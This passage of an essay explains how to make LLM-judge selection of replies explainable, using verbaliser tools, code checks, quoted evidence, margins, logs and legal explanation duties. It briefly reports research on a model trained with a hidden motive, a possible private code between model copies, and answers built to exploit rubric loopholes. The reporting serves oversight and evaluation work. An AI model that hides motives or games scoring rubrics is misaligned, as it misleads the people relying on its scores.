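$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Here h is the original list, ĥ is the reconstruction and h̄ is the average list over many texts. The measure has the same form as R-squared, so 1 would be a perfect reconstruction. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

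A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. The two copies could in principle develop a private code, because the formula doesn't require the text to make sense to a person. The researchers discourage this by first training both copies on ordinary summaries, then penalising the verbaliser for straying too far from its earlier writing style. The reconstructions also leave 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained. If a judge's bias against long replies occupies a small part of its activations, the text could omit that bias and still score highly.

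Researchers therefore check the texts in other ways, most easily by comparing them with what the model was reading. This often exposes invented details, such as a quoted phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the texts usually get the general theme right even when the specifics are false, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the texts for several neighbouring words. Claims about the model's own reasoning are harder to check because there is no original to compare them with.

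One way to test those claims is to edit the text and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet about a carrot, the verbaliser's text mentioned a coming rhyme on "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit references to mouse references, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and steered the model with the difference between them. The steering succeeded only about half the time, but when it did, the model often ended the line with "mouse" or "house" instead, so the text had identified something that influenced the output.

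Evidence can also come from outside the model. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the texts suggested that it was persistently treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not. They found the fault by inspecting the data, so the finding doesn't depend on trusting the texts.

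The tool also had modest success in an audit of a model that Anthropic had trained to have a hidden motive. An automated auditor had to identify the motive without seeing the training data. The auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the tool and less than 3% without it.

If the shop applied such a tool to its judge, it might find text suggesting that the judge was treating a reply as long-winded just before it scored the tone. To confirm this good lead, the shop would shorten the reply without changing its tone, or steer against the direction for length, and see whether the score rose. Without that step, the text is another plausible explanation from a language model, although the reconstruction test gives it somewhat better support than a reason the judge writes about itself. Anthropic reads the texts for recurring themes and looks for independent confirmation. Lindsey reports that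 tools of this kind already support monitors in regular use at Anthropic but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### Who can run these tests

All of these tests require access to the model's activations. A company that rents a closed model gets back only text, sometimes with probabilities for the next word. For this reason, *Inside the Unfair Judge* could test GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini only through their inputs and outputs. The provider could run the tests itself, but its customers would have to rely on its account of the results.

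The tests are hard to run even with open weights. Mukherjee and Sitaram could intervene on only 41 of their 50 judges, because the others were too large for their computers' memory or had necessary layers that they couldn't access. Training a text translator requires reinforcement learning on two copies of the model, and using it means generating hundreds of words or word parts for every list of activations. Anthropic has released trained translators for several open models, but they help a shop only if its judge is one of those models.

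Studying an open model that gives similar scores may not show how a company's closed judge works, because the two models could reach those scores in different ways. Rudin makes the same objection to approximating COMPAS. The company could replace its judge with an open model and run the tests on that, but the results would describe the new judge's scores, not those used to select the replies it has already sent.

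## Building a selection procedure that can be explained better

A builder who can't explain why a judge gave a 5 for tone can still reduce how much the judge decides and make more of its decisions checkable. Five changes help, and each has a drawback.

### 1. Let programs check what programs can check

A program can check whether a reply is short enough, whether its refund amount matches the order and whether a quotation appears in its source. Such a verdict is fully open to inspection, because the check is the criterion. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, divides its 2,159 rubric items between programs and a judge. The programs check, for example, whether a required file exists or a forbidden action appears in a log, and the judge scores open-ended qualities such as coherence.

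*ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026) took the idea much further by having language models translate whole rubrics, including criteria like cogency and emotional appeal, into Python programs that score a text without any judge. Code can also express rules that a weighted sum can't. For example, if a patient mentions a penicillin allergy, the program can penalise recommending amoxicillin without a warning. Three models each wrote three versions of the programs, two of them with access to text-processing tools. The table shows how often each method preferred the better of two answers.

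| Test set | GPT-5.5, no rubric | Written rubric, Qwen3-30B as judge | Programs, median of nine | Programs, best of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical) | 64% | 52% | 48% | 53% |
| ArgQuality (arguments) | 90% | 76% | 81% | 91% |
| HelpSteer (general) | 79% | 62% | 65% | 75% |

The last column flatters the programs, because a different version won each time and a builder couldn't have known which one to pick. The typical program did about as well as a small judge with the written rubric and clearly worse than GPT-5.5. (Ties count as errors here, which may be why some programs fell below 50%.)

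Readable code can still measure the wrong thing. One generated function, called "score_accuracy", declared a maximum of 20 points although its parts added up to 19. Anyone who reads the code can find that mistake, which is an advantage over a neural network. But a program that looks for words and patterns can't determine whether medical advice is true, even if its name says "accuracy". The shop should therefore move to code only those criteria that a check captures fully. Even these checks need care, because a search for "30 days" misses "a month" and accepts "your 30 days have expired".

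### 2. Ask narrow questions and require quotations

For everything else, the builder can replace a broad rating such as "tone, 1 to 5" with questions such as "Does the reply apologise for the problem?" The judge answers yes or no and quotes the sentence that supports a yes. A program checks that the quoted sentence is in the reply, and a person can read the sentence and disagree with the judge's answer.

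*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests a system of this kind called RULERS. A language model first turns a rubric into a checklist, which had 20 items in the tests, and the system reuses it unchanged for every text. The judge marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present, and supplies word-for-word quotations that a program looks up in the text. Each item's type determines what evidence it needs: a sentence, a paragraph, or a statement about the whole document with supporting passages. A fourth type covers qualities that no short quotation can establish, and the system can flag those cases for a person to review.

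The last stage uses 200 examples scored by people to adjust the scores to match human ones. Hong and colleagues made the same adjustment to a judge that returns one direct score, so that the comparison would be fair. The figures below show GPT-4o-mini's agreement with human scores, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Texts | One direct score, adjusted | RULERS without quotations | Full RULERS |
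|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Summaries | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Essays by learners of English | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Short texts written from data | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The checklist helped a lot on essays. Quotations added a little on all four sets, but each gain is small compared with its statistical uncertainty, so the main reason to require quotations is that people can check them. (The evidence-first judges described earlier were also harder to sway with padding.) The judge models are old, and a stronger one might gain less from the structure.

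The adjustment stage makes the result harder to explain because it combines the scores through a regression with squares and products. A team that only needs to pick the best output can skip this stage, since uniformly harsh scoring doesn't change the ranking.

If the judge's quotation matches the reply, that proves only that the reply contains those words. They may not support the verdict or may not be what produced it. A quotation also can't prove an absence, so when the judge says that reply A contains no apology, somebody has to read all of reply A to confirm it.

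It is less certain that yes/no questions make judges more reliable. In *Autorubric*, which introduces an open-source toolkit for rubric-based judging, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) report that Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference label on 87% of yes/no verdicts about factual accuracy, but on only 38% to 58% of verdicts on graded criteria such as helpfulness. However, the test had only one yes/no criterion, and yes/no questions are easier to get right by chance. On the graded criteria, the judge was within one step of the reference 85% to 93% of the time.

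Judges can disagree even on narrow questions. When Rao and Callison-Burch had two judges apply 931 yes/no criteria to reports from three research agents, the judges disagreed 21.5% of the time. The rate was 14% to 15% for criteria about listing items or going into depth, and 28% for criteria about critical analysis. Very elaborate rubrics may not help. In their survey of rubrics, Chen and colleagues cite evidence that examples bring judges closer to human raters and that too much complexity has the opposite effect.

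### Checking whether the grounds are complete

A justification can quote a real and relevant passage and still leave out something essential. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *RGDT-Bench*, using decisions that apply written rules to a case, such as whether a contract permits something. In their example, two answers correctly reject an insurance claim. One gives a missed deadline as the reason but leaves out a valid waiver of that deadline. The other takes the waiver into account and rejects the claim because the policy doesn't cover the loss.

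The researchers extracted the stated grounds from about 86,000 responses by six models and compared them with the grounds that the rules require. On average, 40.2% of the correct answers had incomplete or inconsistent grounds. That figure is probably too high, because automatic labelling marked as complete only 78.5% of the justifications that human reviewers considered complete. If the labelling error rate were the same for correct answers, the true figure would be closer to 29%.

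Existing evaluators were poor at detecting these gaps. Given two correct answers, only one of which had complete grounds, the best of 17 evaluators ranked the complete one higher 57.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Zhao and colleagues then trained a scoring model on the completeness labels, and it reached 69.2%. The same base model reached 58.9% when trained only on whether answers were correct.

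The improvement in selection was much smaller. Out of 16 candidates, the new model picked one with complete grounds 60.7% of the time, compared with 59.5% for the model trained on correctness and 51.0% for a random pick. The shop could use such a model to detect replies that ignore an exception in its refund policy. But the model is another neural network whose scores need explaining, and it assesses the support given in an answer, which may differ from what caused the answer.

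### 3. Judge criteria separately and combine them in code

The third change is to give the judge one criterion per call and let ordinary code choose the winner. Separate calls prevent the wording of one criterion from affecting the score on another, although they don't always make the scores more accurate. Choosing the winner in code prevents the judge from changing the selection rule.

Judges sometimes depart from the criteria they are given. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave judges rubrics written by people and examined their errors. One judge noted that an answer failed a mandatory requirement to provide complete replacement code, but chose it anyway because it explained the problem better. In another case both answers met every criterion, so the judge preferred one for reflecting "healthy hydration practices", which the rubric didn't mention.

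Code can enforce a mandatory requirement exactly. If G is the set of candidates that pass every mandatory check, the selection rule becomes

$$y^{*} = \arg\max_{y \in G} \; \sum_j w_j \, s_j(x, y)$$

A warm tone can then no longer make up for a false promise. The rule must also specify what happens if no candidate passes, for instance that the generator runs again.

The procedure must also cover criteria that the judge cannot assess. *Autorubric* lets a judge report that it cannot assess a criterion, and the builder decides whether to skip that criterion, count it as zero, give partial credit or treat it as failed. This decision can change which reply wins. For example, a reply that earns 4 of 6 points scores 0.67. If the judge can't assess a one-point criterion that the reply had failed, skipping it raises the score to 4 out of 5, or 0.80.

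The main drawback is the number of calls. Scoring three replies on four criteria takes 12 calls, and a second judge doubles that. In Hong and colleagues' tests on essays, scoring each quality in a separate call used about four times as much text as asking for a single direct score. RULERS, which applies the whole checklist at once, used more than three times as much as the direct score.

### Scoring models with a readable output per criterion

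A trained scoring model can also return separate scores, without all those calls. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, ArmoRM, which produces 19 named scores, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A second, smaller network uses the request to set the weight of each score, so that safety can count for more in a dangerous request than in a maths problem. The total is the weighted sum of the scores.

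This network takes the request as input but not the answer, so all candidates for one request get the same weights. A builder could log these weights and produce the same kind of table as the shop's. But the weights change with every request, and nobody can read why the network produced them. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, can summarise ArmoRM by averaging the internal directions of its 19 scores, but treats that average as only an approximation because the direction behind the total varies with the request.

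The names of the scores need the same caution as any criterion score. Wang and colleagues found that most of the 19 scores rose strongly with verbosity, so they subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others. They chose the multiple so that the correlation with verbosity was zero on one reference dataset, but it may not be zero on refund replies. All 19 scores are also weighted sums of the same activations, taken from a network that had already learned to predict overall preference, which makes them probes on a black box in the sense used in the last section.

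ArmoRM still chose well on RewardBench, a test of whether scoring models prefer the better answer. It scored 89.0, while the ordinary reward model it was built on scored 83.6. The extra training data may account for some of that gain. On *RubricBench*, which has many pairs where the worse answer looks better, ArmoRM was right 50.3% of the time, about the same as chance.

Later models change where the named scores come from. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) predicts the reward from concepts such as helpfulness and correctness, and needs fewer human labels because it requests only the most informative ones. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) drops the list of criteria and splits the network's activations into many features, few of which are active at once. A builder can then change the weight of a single feature. *RewardExplainer*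 (2026) argues that explanations based on a fixed list of criteria, such as correctness or clarity, can't reveal a scoring pattern that nobody thought to list. Its method looks for such patterns and tests them by adding the relevant behaviour to a response or removing it.

### 4. Set a minimum margin

The shop should decide in advance how large a lead counts as a win, and report a tie or ask a person to choose when the lead is smaller. To set this margin, it can score the same replies several times and see how much the differences between their scores vary. It can also check whether a second judge finds the same lead. In one of Rao and Callison-Burch's comparisons of research agents, the top agent's lead over the next was statistically significant with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge (p = 0.003) but not with Gemini 3 Flash (p = 0.219).

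This makes the explanation more honest, because the shop no longer tells a customer that B was better when the scores don't support that. It may not catch many bad replies, since small margins were a weak sign of error in the experiments described earlier. It also takes staff time, and a short list of yes/no criteria will produce many ties.

### 5. Keep a full record

The log should hold every candidate, each score and quotation, the exact prompts, the model version, the winning margin and how the system broke any tie. *Claw-Eval* stores the evidence behind each verdict, so a reader can trace the final score to the log entry or file that supports it. RULERS records which version of its checklist the judge used by storing a hash, a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone edits the text. *Autorubric* saves the number that controls its random choices, such as the order of answer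 options, so a rerun repeats them.

A full record contains customers' messages, so the shop also has to limit who can read it and how long it is kept. Even with a full record, the shop can't rerun a judge model that its provider has withdrawn.

### The refund replies again

Suppose the shop rebuilds its rubric this way, and reply C promises a 60-day return period when the policy allows 30 days. The results below are invented.

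| Criterion | Decided by | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the 30-day return period (mandatory) | Program | Yes | Yes | No |
| Refund amount matches the order (mandatory) | Program | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explains how to return the item (2 points) | Judge, with quotation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Says when the money will arrive (2 points) | Judge, with quotation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Apologises (1 point) | Judge, with quotation | No | Yes | Yes |
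| Sounds warm (1 point) | Judge | No | Yes | Yes |
| Total | Code | 4 | 4 | Excluded |

B now ties with A, so the shop sends the case to an employee. The record also shows that C would have won with 6 points if it had given the right period, so the employee may prefer to correct that number and send C.

An outsider can now check most of this explanation. They can check the first two rows against the policy and the order. For the next three, they can read the quoted sentences or look through a short reply for what the judge says is missing. The exclusion and the tie follow from the published rule.

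It is still just as hard to tell whether warmth caused the judge's "yes" to "sounds warm", but that answer is now worth one point out of six. The point still matters, since B would have lost to A without it. The judge's correct answers may also have the wrong causes. For example, it might output "yes" to "apologises" whenever a reply is polite, which would be correct here but wrong for a polite reply with no apology. The shop still needs the editing tests to check for this. The table also doesn't explain why the generator never wrote a reply that got everything right.

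### Easy to check, but not what matters

The new rubric has a flaw that none of the five steps would reveal. If the shop doesn't know when the money will arrive, a reply that says so gets no points for the fourth row, while a reply with an invented date gets two.

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie et al., 2026) is a test built around this problem. Each task is worded to elicit a firm conclusion that the supplied documents can't support, so an honest answer has to explain why they don't support one. A language model writes a rubric for the task. A second model reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score well, and a judge scores that answer and an honest one. The rubric fails if the designed answer scores at least as high as the honest one and another model finds that the designed answer makes a claim the evidence rules out.

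One task was to give, as a single percentage, the chance that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents reported no trials of prevention. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave 15 points for a number with one decimal place, 15 for not hedging, and 20 for the answer "0.0%", on the grounds that no trials existed. The designed answer followed this reasoning and scored 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

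Rubrics from 11 models failed on 8% to 26% of 150 tasks. Claude Opus 5's rubrics failed least often and GPT-5.4-mini's most often. On 45 tasks chosen for their difficulty, the failure rates were 36% to 98%. Telling three of the models to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered their failure rates, but only to between 22% and 49%. Rubrics that followed the researchers' own statement of what each set of documents supports never failed on those 45 tasks. This is encouraging but expected, because the same statement defined a violation.

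The exact rates are uncertain because they depend on which model checks for violations. When Qin and colleagues changed only that model, keeping one model's rubrics, answers and scores fixed, the failure rate rose from 33% to 76% with one replacement and to 67% with another. The answers were also designed to exploit the rubric, which makes them a harsher test than the shop's drafts. But choosing the highest-scoring of many drafts still favours any that happen to fit a loophole, and training the generator on the same scores would make such drafts more common.

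Precise criteria can make exploitation easier. *PReMISE* audits rubrics in four ways: whether the criteria are well formed, whether scores are consistent, whether scores predict human preferences, and how easily a response can score well while defeating a criterion's purpose. No source of rubrics did best on all four. Of the six methods compared, the one whose rubrics were hardest to exploit also had the lowest agreement between judges. A developer who checks only that judges agree could therefore miss a loophole.

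The method's own criteria were fairly specific, which gave the attacking model a clear target, and 46.4% of its attempts succeeded. The researchers then edited the criteria, for instance by stating what should earn no credit or by capping the score when something essential was missing. The success rate fell to 36.0%, and the agreement between judges barely changed. The shop could edit its criterion in the same way, by giving the two points for "a date from the payment system, or a statement that the date is not yet known".

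### Who should write the criteria

*RubricBench* compares criteria written by models with criteria written by people. Its 1,147 pairs of answers are deliberately difficult. The people who wrote criteria saw only the request, not the answers, and a senior reviewer merged two independent versions. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human preference.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
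|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |

Generating more criteria didn't close the gap. With Gemini 3 Flash, two random criteria from the human rubric gave 75.4%, far more than the model's own criteria did, however many it generated. One user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year", without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to ask for the rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favoured an answer with a made-up rate of 3%.

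The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary requests, and newer models may write better rubrics. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, suggest that models can often think of the right criteria but fail to recognise which ones matter. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to generate 336 to 478 criteria for each of four legal review tasks, which covered 87.6% of the criteria in rubrics written by senior practitioners. When an automatic method picked the top 60, coverage dropped to 34.9%, although a selection made using the practitioners' rubrics could have kept all 87.6%.

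That method ranked criteria by how closely they resembled others in the pool, so it favoured repeated points over rare but important ones. A better ranking method would presumably lose less. A single call to the same model covered 78% on average across the three types of task. This also suggests that the ranking was a large part of the problem, unless the rubric from that call was much longer than 60 items. A language model decided which criteria matched, and no person checked its decisions.

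Both studies support dividing the work. A model can propose a long list of criteria, and someone who knows the job can choose from it. This takes an expert's time, but unlike a rubric generated and applied by models, it lets the shop say who decided what counts and why.

### Does readable selection cost quality?

Rudin argues that a model can be readable without being less accurate, at least when the features in its data are already meaningful. Some of the evidence here supports this. ArmoRM beat the ordinary reward model it was built on, the sparse-autoencoder model outperformed conventional ones, and human criteria raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on difficult pairs by 29 points.

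These results don't really test Rudin's claim, because in each case a neural network still produces the scores. The programs in *ExecRubrics* come closest to testing it, since a person can read every step. They did well on arguments and poorly on medical answers, where quality depends more on whether the content is true. Dhole and colleagues didn't test whether people could understand the programs, and they point out that more expressive ones may be harder to follow. Gunjal and colleagues' judge also did better when it weighed the whole rubric itself than when a fixed formula weighed it.

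Zhang and colleagues acknowledge another drawback of yes/no checklists, which is that they favour what a judge can verify over nuance and so suit creative writing poorly. A refund reply has less nuance to lose. The shop can measure the loss by running the old and new procedures on a few hundred requests and having employees choose between the two selected replies without knowing which procedure selected each one.

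## Wording the claim for users, auditors and people who are refused

Once the shop has rebuilt and tested its procedure, somebody has to describe it to customers and auditors. "We select our replies transparently" could mean any of four things, and each needs different evidence. The table lists them from weakest to strongest. (The figures in the third model sentence are invented.)

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Model sentence |
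|---|---|---|
| 1. We publish the criteria | The full rubric with scales, weights and tie-break, matching the text the judge receives | "A language model rates each draft reply for accuracy, completeness and tone. Here are its instructions." |
| 2. Anyone with the log can recompute the choice | Every candidate, score and weight from the original run, and a check that past choices come out the same | "Reply B won by 0.1 points. It beat reply A because it scored higher for tone." |
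| 3. The scores respond to the named criteria and not to the cues on this list | Editing tests on the system's own kind of material, with the judge's version, the date and the error rates | "In November 2026 we removed the apology from 200 replies, and the tone score fell for 184. Changing the customer's name changed it for 5 of 200, no more than a plain rerun did." |
| 4. We know what causes the scores | For a program, its code. For a neural network, a tested account of the computation behind the score | "The program excluded reply C because it gives a return period of 60 days instead of 30." |

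A builder should make each claim separately, because a stronger claim doesn't always include the weaker ones. For example, a judge's criterion scores might pass every editing test even though the judge picks the winner with an overall verdict that no formula reproduces.

In a typical pipeline, a rented language model scores several criteria and ordinary code adds up the scores. The builder can make the first claim once the rubric is public, and the second if the system kept the scores. The third requires tests on the builder's own judge, and some criteria will probably fail them, given the results for other judges. Nobody can yet make the fourth claim about a language model's scores.

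One system can support different claims for different criteria. In the shop's rebuilt rubric, the fourth claim holds for the return period and the refund amount, which a program checks. The third claim might hold for the apology once the shop has tested it. For "sounds warm", the shop may be able to make only the second claim.

The third claim also needs the most careful wording. It covers only the cues on the list, and it stops applying when the provider changes the model. Even if none of 100 edited replies gets a different score, the true rate of change could be about 3%, because at that rate all 100 would keep their scores about one time in twenty. If a test fails, the shop should publish that too, for instance by saying that longer replies tend to score slightly lower for tone.

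### Words that claim too much

The word "because" can easily turn a claim that the log supports into one that it doesn't. "We sent reply B instead of reply A because it was warmer" implies both that B had the higher tone score and that B got that score because it was warmer. The log supports only the first claim, so the safe wording is "because it scored higher for tone."

Verbs need the same care. "We ask the judge to reward accuracy" is true if the prompt contains that instruction, but "the judge rewards accuracy" has to be tested. If the shop shows customers the judge's written reason, it should label that text as the judge's comment on the reply, not as the reason for the choice.

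A customer probably wants an explanation of a sentence or two and the name of someone who can correct a mistake. If the result was close, the explanation should say that another reply scored almost the same and might have been chosen on a second run. An auditor needs the full log and all the test results, including the bad ones. The words "transparent" and "explainable" do little harm in a heading if the next sentence states which of the four claims the builder is making.

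### When a true reason doesn't help

Even the fourth claim doesn't guarantee a good explanation for someone whose request a system has refused. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* shows this with rules that are exact and fully known. One of its test cases is an invented application for US public housing. The family has net assets above the $100,000 limit and owns a home it could live in, and either fact alone bars it from admission.

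Gemma-4-12B received the rules and the application, and generated an explanation that the family's assets were over the limit. The explanation is true and cites the right regulation. But if the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, it will be refused again because of the home.

An explanation gives recourse if changing the facts it names could reverse the decision without the person changing their request. To do this, it must name at least one fact from every independent reason for the refusal. A reason is a set of facts that is enough for a refusal whatever else is true, but would not be enough if any fact were removed from it. If the explanation misses one of these sets completely, the person can change everything it names and still be refused. When every set is covered, some change to the named facts will lead to approval.

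A single fact can be enough when all the reasons share it. One of the rule systems in the study controls permissions on a code-hosting site, and its reasons for refusing a request share a fact about the person's role. Any one correct reason therefore includes a fact that could reverse the decision if it changed.

The study covers seven rule systems, four for computer access and software settings and three for US food assistance, public housing and student aid. Each is a small program, so a computer could work out the reasons for every possible refusal. In six of the seven, 95% to 100% of refusals with two or more reasons had no single correct reason that gave recourse.

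Twenty language models then wrote 141,750 explanations for refusals from these systems. Another model listed the facts that each explanation gave as reasons, and the program checked whether changing those facts could lead to approval. One person checked 200 of the lists, and they gave the same result 95% of the time. On refusals with several reasons, changing the listed facts could lead to approval for 92% to 99% of the explanations from each of five commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and for 23% to 70% from each of the 11 smallest open models. When there were four or more reasons, the commercial models averaged 84%.

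An evaluator who checked only whether the explanations were correct would have missed these failures. The program could check whether an explanation disclosed a rule that had led to the refusal. When a refusal had several reasons, this check was about as good as guessing at separating explanations that gave recourse from those that didn't (AUC 0.49). When a refusal had only one reason, the AUC reached 0.93 for the small open models, which makes sense because one true reason is then all the person needs.

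Three judges also rated 2,800 of the explanations for refusals with several reasons. The table shows how well their answers to two questions identified the explanations that gave recourse.

| Judge | "Are the reasons true?" (AUC) | "Would acting on this work?" (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.56 | 0.67 |

The judges gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness, so the first question filtered out very few. The second question worked much better, but only with a strong judge, and identifying which judges were strong enough required the exact program.

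The recourse figures are generous, because an explanation got credit if some change to the facts it named would work, even if it didn't say which change. The study also had 13 models, 11 small and two commercial, write directly to the person who had made the request. When the program made exactly the changes each explanation proposed, the request succeeded for only 8% to 56% of the explanations, depending on the model. Nobody checked the extraction of those proposals by hand, so these figures are less certain.

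Telling the models to name every rule behind the refusal raised the rate of recourse by 14 to 61 percentage points for the 14 open models that had started below 90%. Asking three small models what the person should change made almost no difference, but the same three averaged 95% when the program gave them a list of all the reasons. A housing agency should therefore have its program compute the reasons and use the language model only to put them into words.

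This matters even more when a chatbot explains the decisions of a system whose rules it can't access. Without the text of the rules, Gemma-4-31B's rate fell from 97% to 58% overall, and from 100% to 15% on public housing.

Some people can't do anything to reverse a refusal. In the three benefit systems, facts that an applicant can't change, such as citizenship, were enough for a refusal in 45% to 86% of the cases with several reasons for refusal. These are shares of the possible cases under simplified rules, not of real applicants. An honest explanation for such a person would include the fact that no change will help, but the study did not measure whether the models' explanations include it.

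Listing every reason can also do harm. In computer security, it reveals more about the rules to an attacker. With public benefits, an incomplete list wastes the applicant's time and money, so the case for a full list is much stronger there.

### Replies that fail on several criteria

The mandatory checks in the shop's rebuilt rubric work like the housing rules. If reply C had both the wrong return period and the wrong refund amount, but the log mentioned only the return period, an employee would correct that and the program would exclude C again. The log should therefore list every failed check, which it won't do if the program stops at the first failure.

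A weighted sum works differently, because points on one criterion can make up for points on another. Under the shop's original rubric, reply C lost to reply B, 3.8 to 3.9, and was behind on both accuracy and tone. One more point on either would have been enough for C to win, so an employee who read that C "lost on accuracy and tone" might improve both when improving one would have been enough.

Suppose a fourth reply, D, scored 3 for accuracy, 3 for completeness and 2 for tone, a total of 2.8. D lost to B on accuracy, but even a 5 for accuracy would have raised its total only to 3.8, and a 5 on either of the other criteria would have raised it less. Anyone with the second claim's log can work out that D needed to improve on at least two criteria. For instance, a 5 for accuracy and a 3 for tone would have given it 4.0.

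The calculation shows which scores would have won, but not which changes to the text would produce them. A rewrite meant to improve accuracy may also change the tone score. The housing study avoids this problem because its rules are exact. The outcome also depends on the other candidates. If an employer's judge ranks job applicants against one another, the employer can tell a rejected applicant what would have won this time, but that may not win against different applicants next time.

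### What the law requires

Laws that require explanations mostly concern decisions about people. When the shop's system chooses among three polite versions of the same refusal, it decides only the wording, as does most selection among draft outputs. The laws become relevant when the selection decides something important about a person. For example, a bank's system might choose between a draft that approves a loan and one that rejects it, or an employer might score job applications the way the shop scores replies.

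In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a law firm's guide, describes this right as covering only decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted this broadly and held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A judge model's scores might also count if a bank bought them from another company and nearly always followed them.

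In case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what "meaningful" requires. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22* summarises the duty as explaining the procedure and principles, not disclosing the algorithm. The Court considered a complex formula insufficient on its own, but suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. If the explanation would reveal trade secrets, an authority or court can examine the information in private and decide what the person may see.

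Publishing a rubric wouldn't meet this standard, because a rubric contains nothing about the particular person. The second claim comes much closer, if someone puts the scores into plain words. The third arguably matters too. If a lender names financial stability as its principle but its judge responds to applicants' surnames, the lender has described a principle it didn't apply. The ruling doesn't seem to require the fourth claim. But the Court's suggestion about different data resembles recourse, so a lender that follows it should check whether the change it mentions would have been enough to alter the decision.

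Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also lets people demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The deployer, which is the organisation that uses the system, must provide them. The right covers high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring, exam marking and public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

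In *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for an Austrian ministry, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) conclude that Article 86 applies somewhat more broadly than the GDPR rule. They read it as covering any use of an AI system's output that can substantially influence the decision, even if a person makes the final choice. It would probably cover an employer who reads a judge's scores before choosing whom to interview.

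It is less clear when people can start using this right. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives 2 August 2026 as the general date of application. But the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the main rules on high-risk systems, which now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the annex.

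Article 86 was not postponed, so on a literal reading it already applies. But the postponed rules include those that determine which systems are high-risk, so a deployer could argue that its system doesn't yet count as high-risk. Nobody seems to have settled the question. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems that are on the market or in use before the postponed rules apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Someone refused a loan by a private lender that uses an older system may have to rely on the GDPR for years.

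The wording of Article 86 fits the second claim best. A deployer could say that a language model rated each application on five criteria, a formula combined the ratings, and low ratings on two criteria led to the rejection. The wording does not clearly require the fourth claim.

In the US, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific principal reasons or explain how to ask for them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

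A lender that used a judge would therefore need the second claim to identify which scores led to the refusal, and tests of the third kind to be confident that the factors it named were the ones that mattered. For the janitor described earlier, a notice citing suspicious income might have left out the influence of ethnicity.

The commentary also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant. That is sensible for a score built from dozens of small factors, where a long list would make the important ones hard to find. But an applicant who fails five separate rules, each sufficient for refusal, needs to hear about all five.
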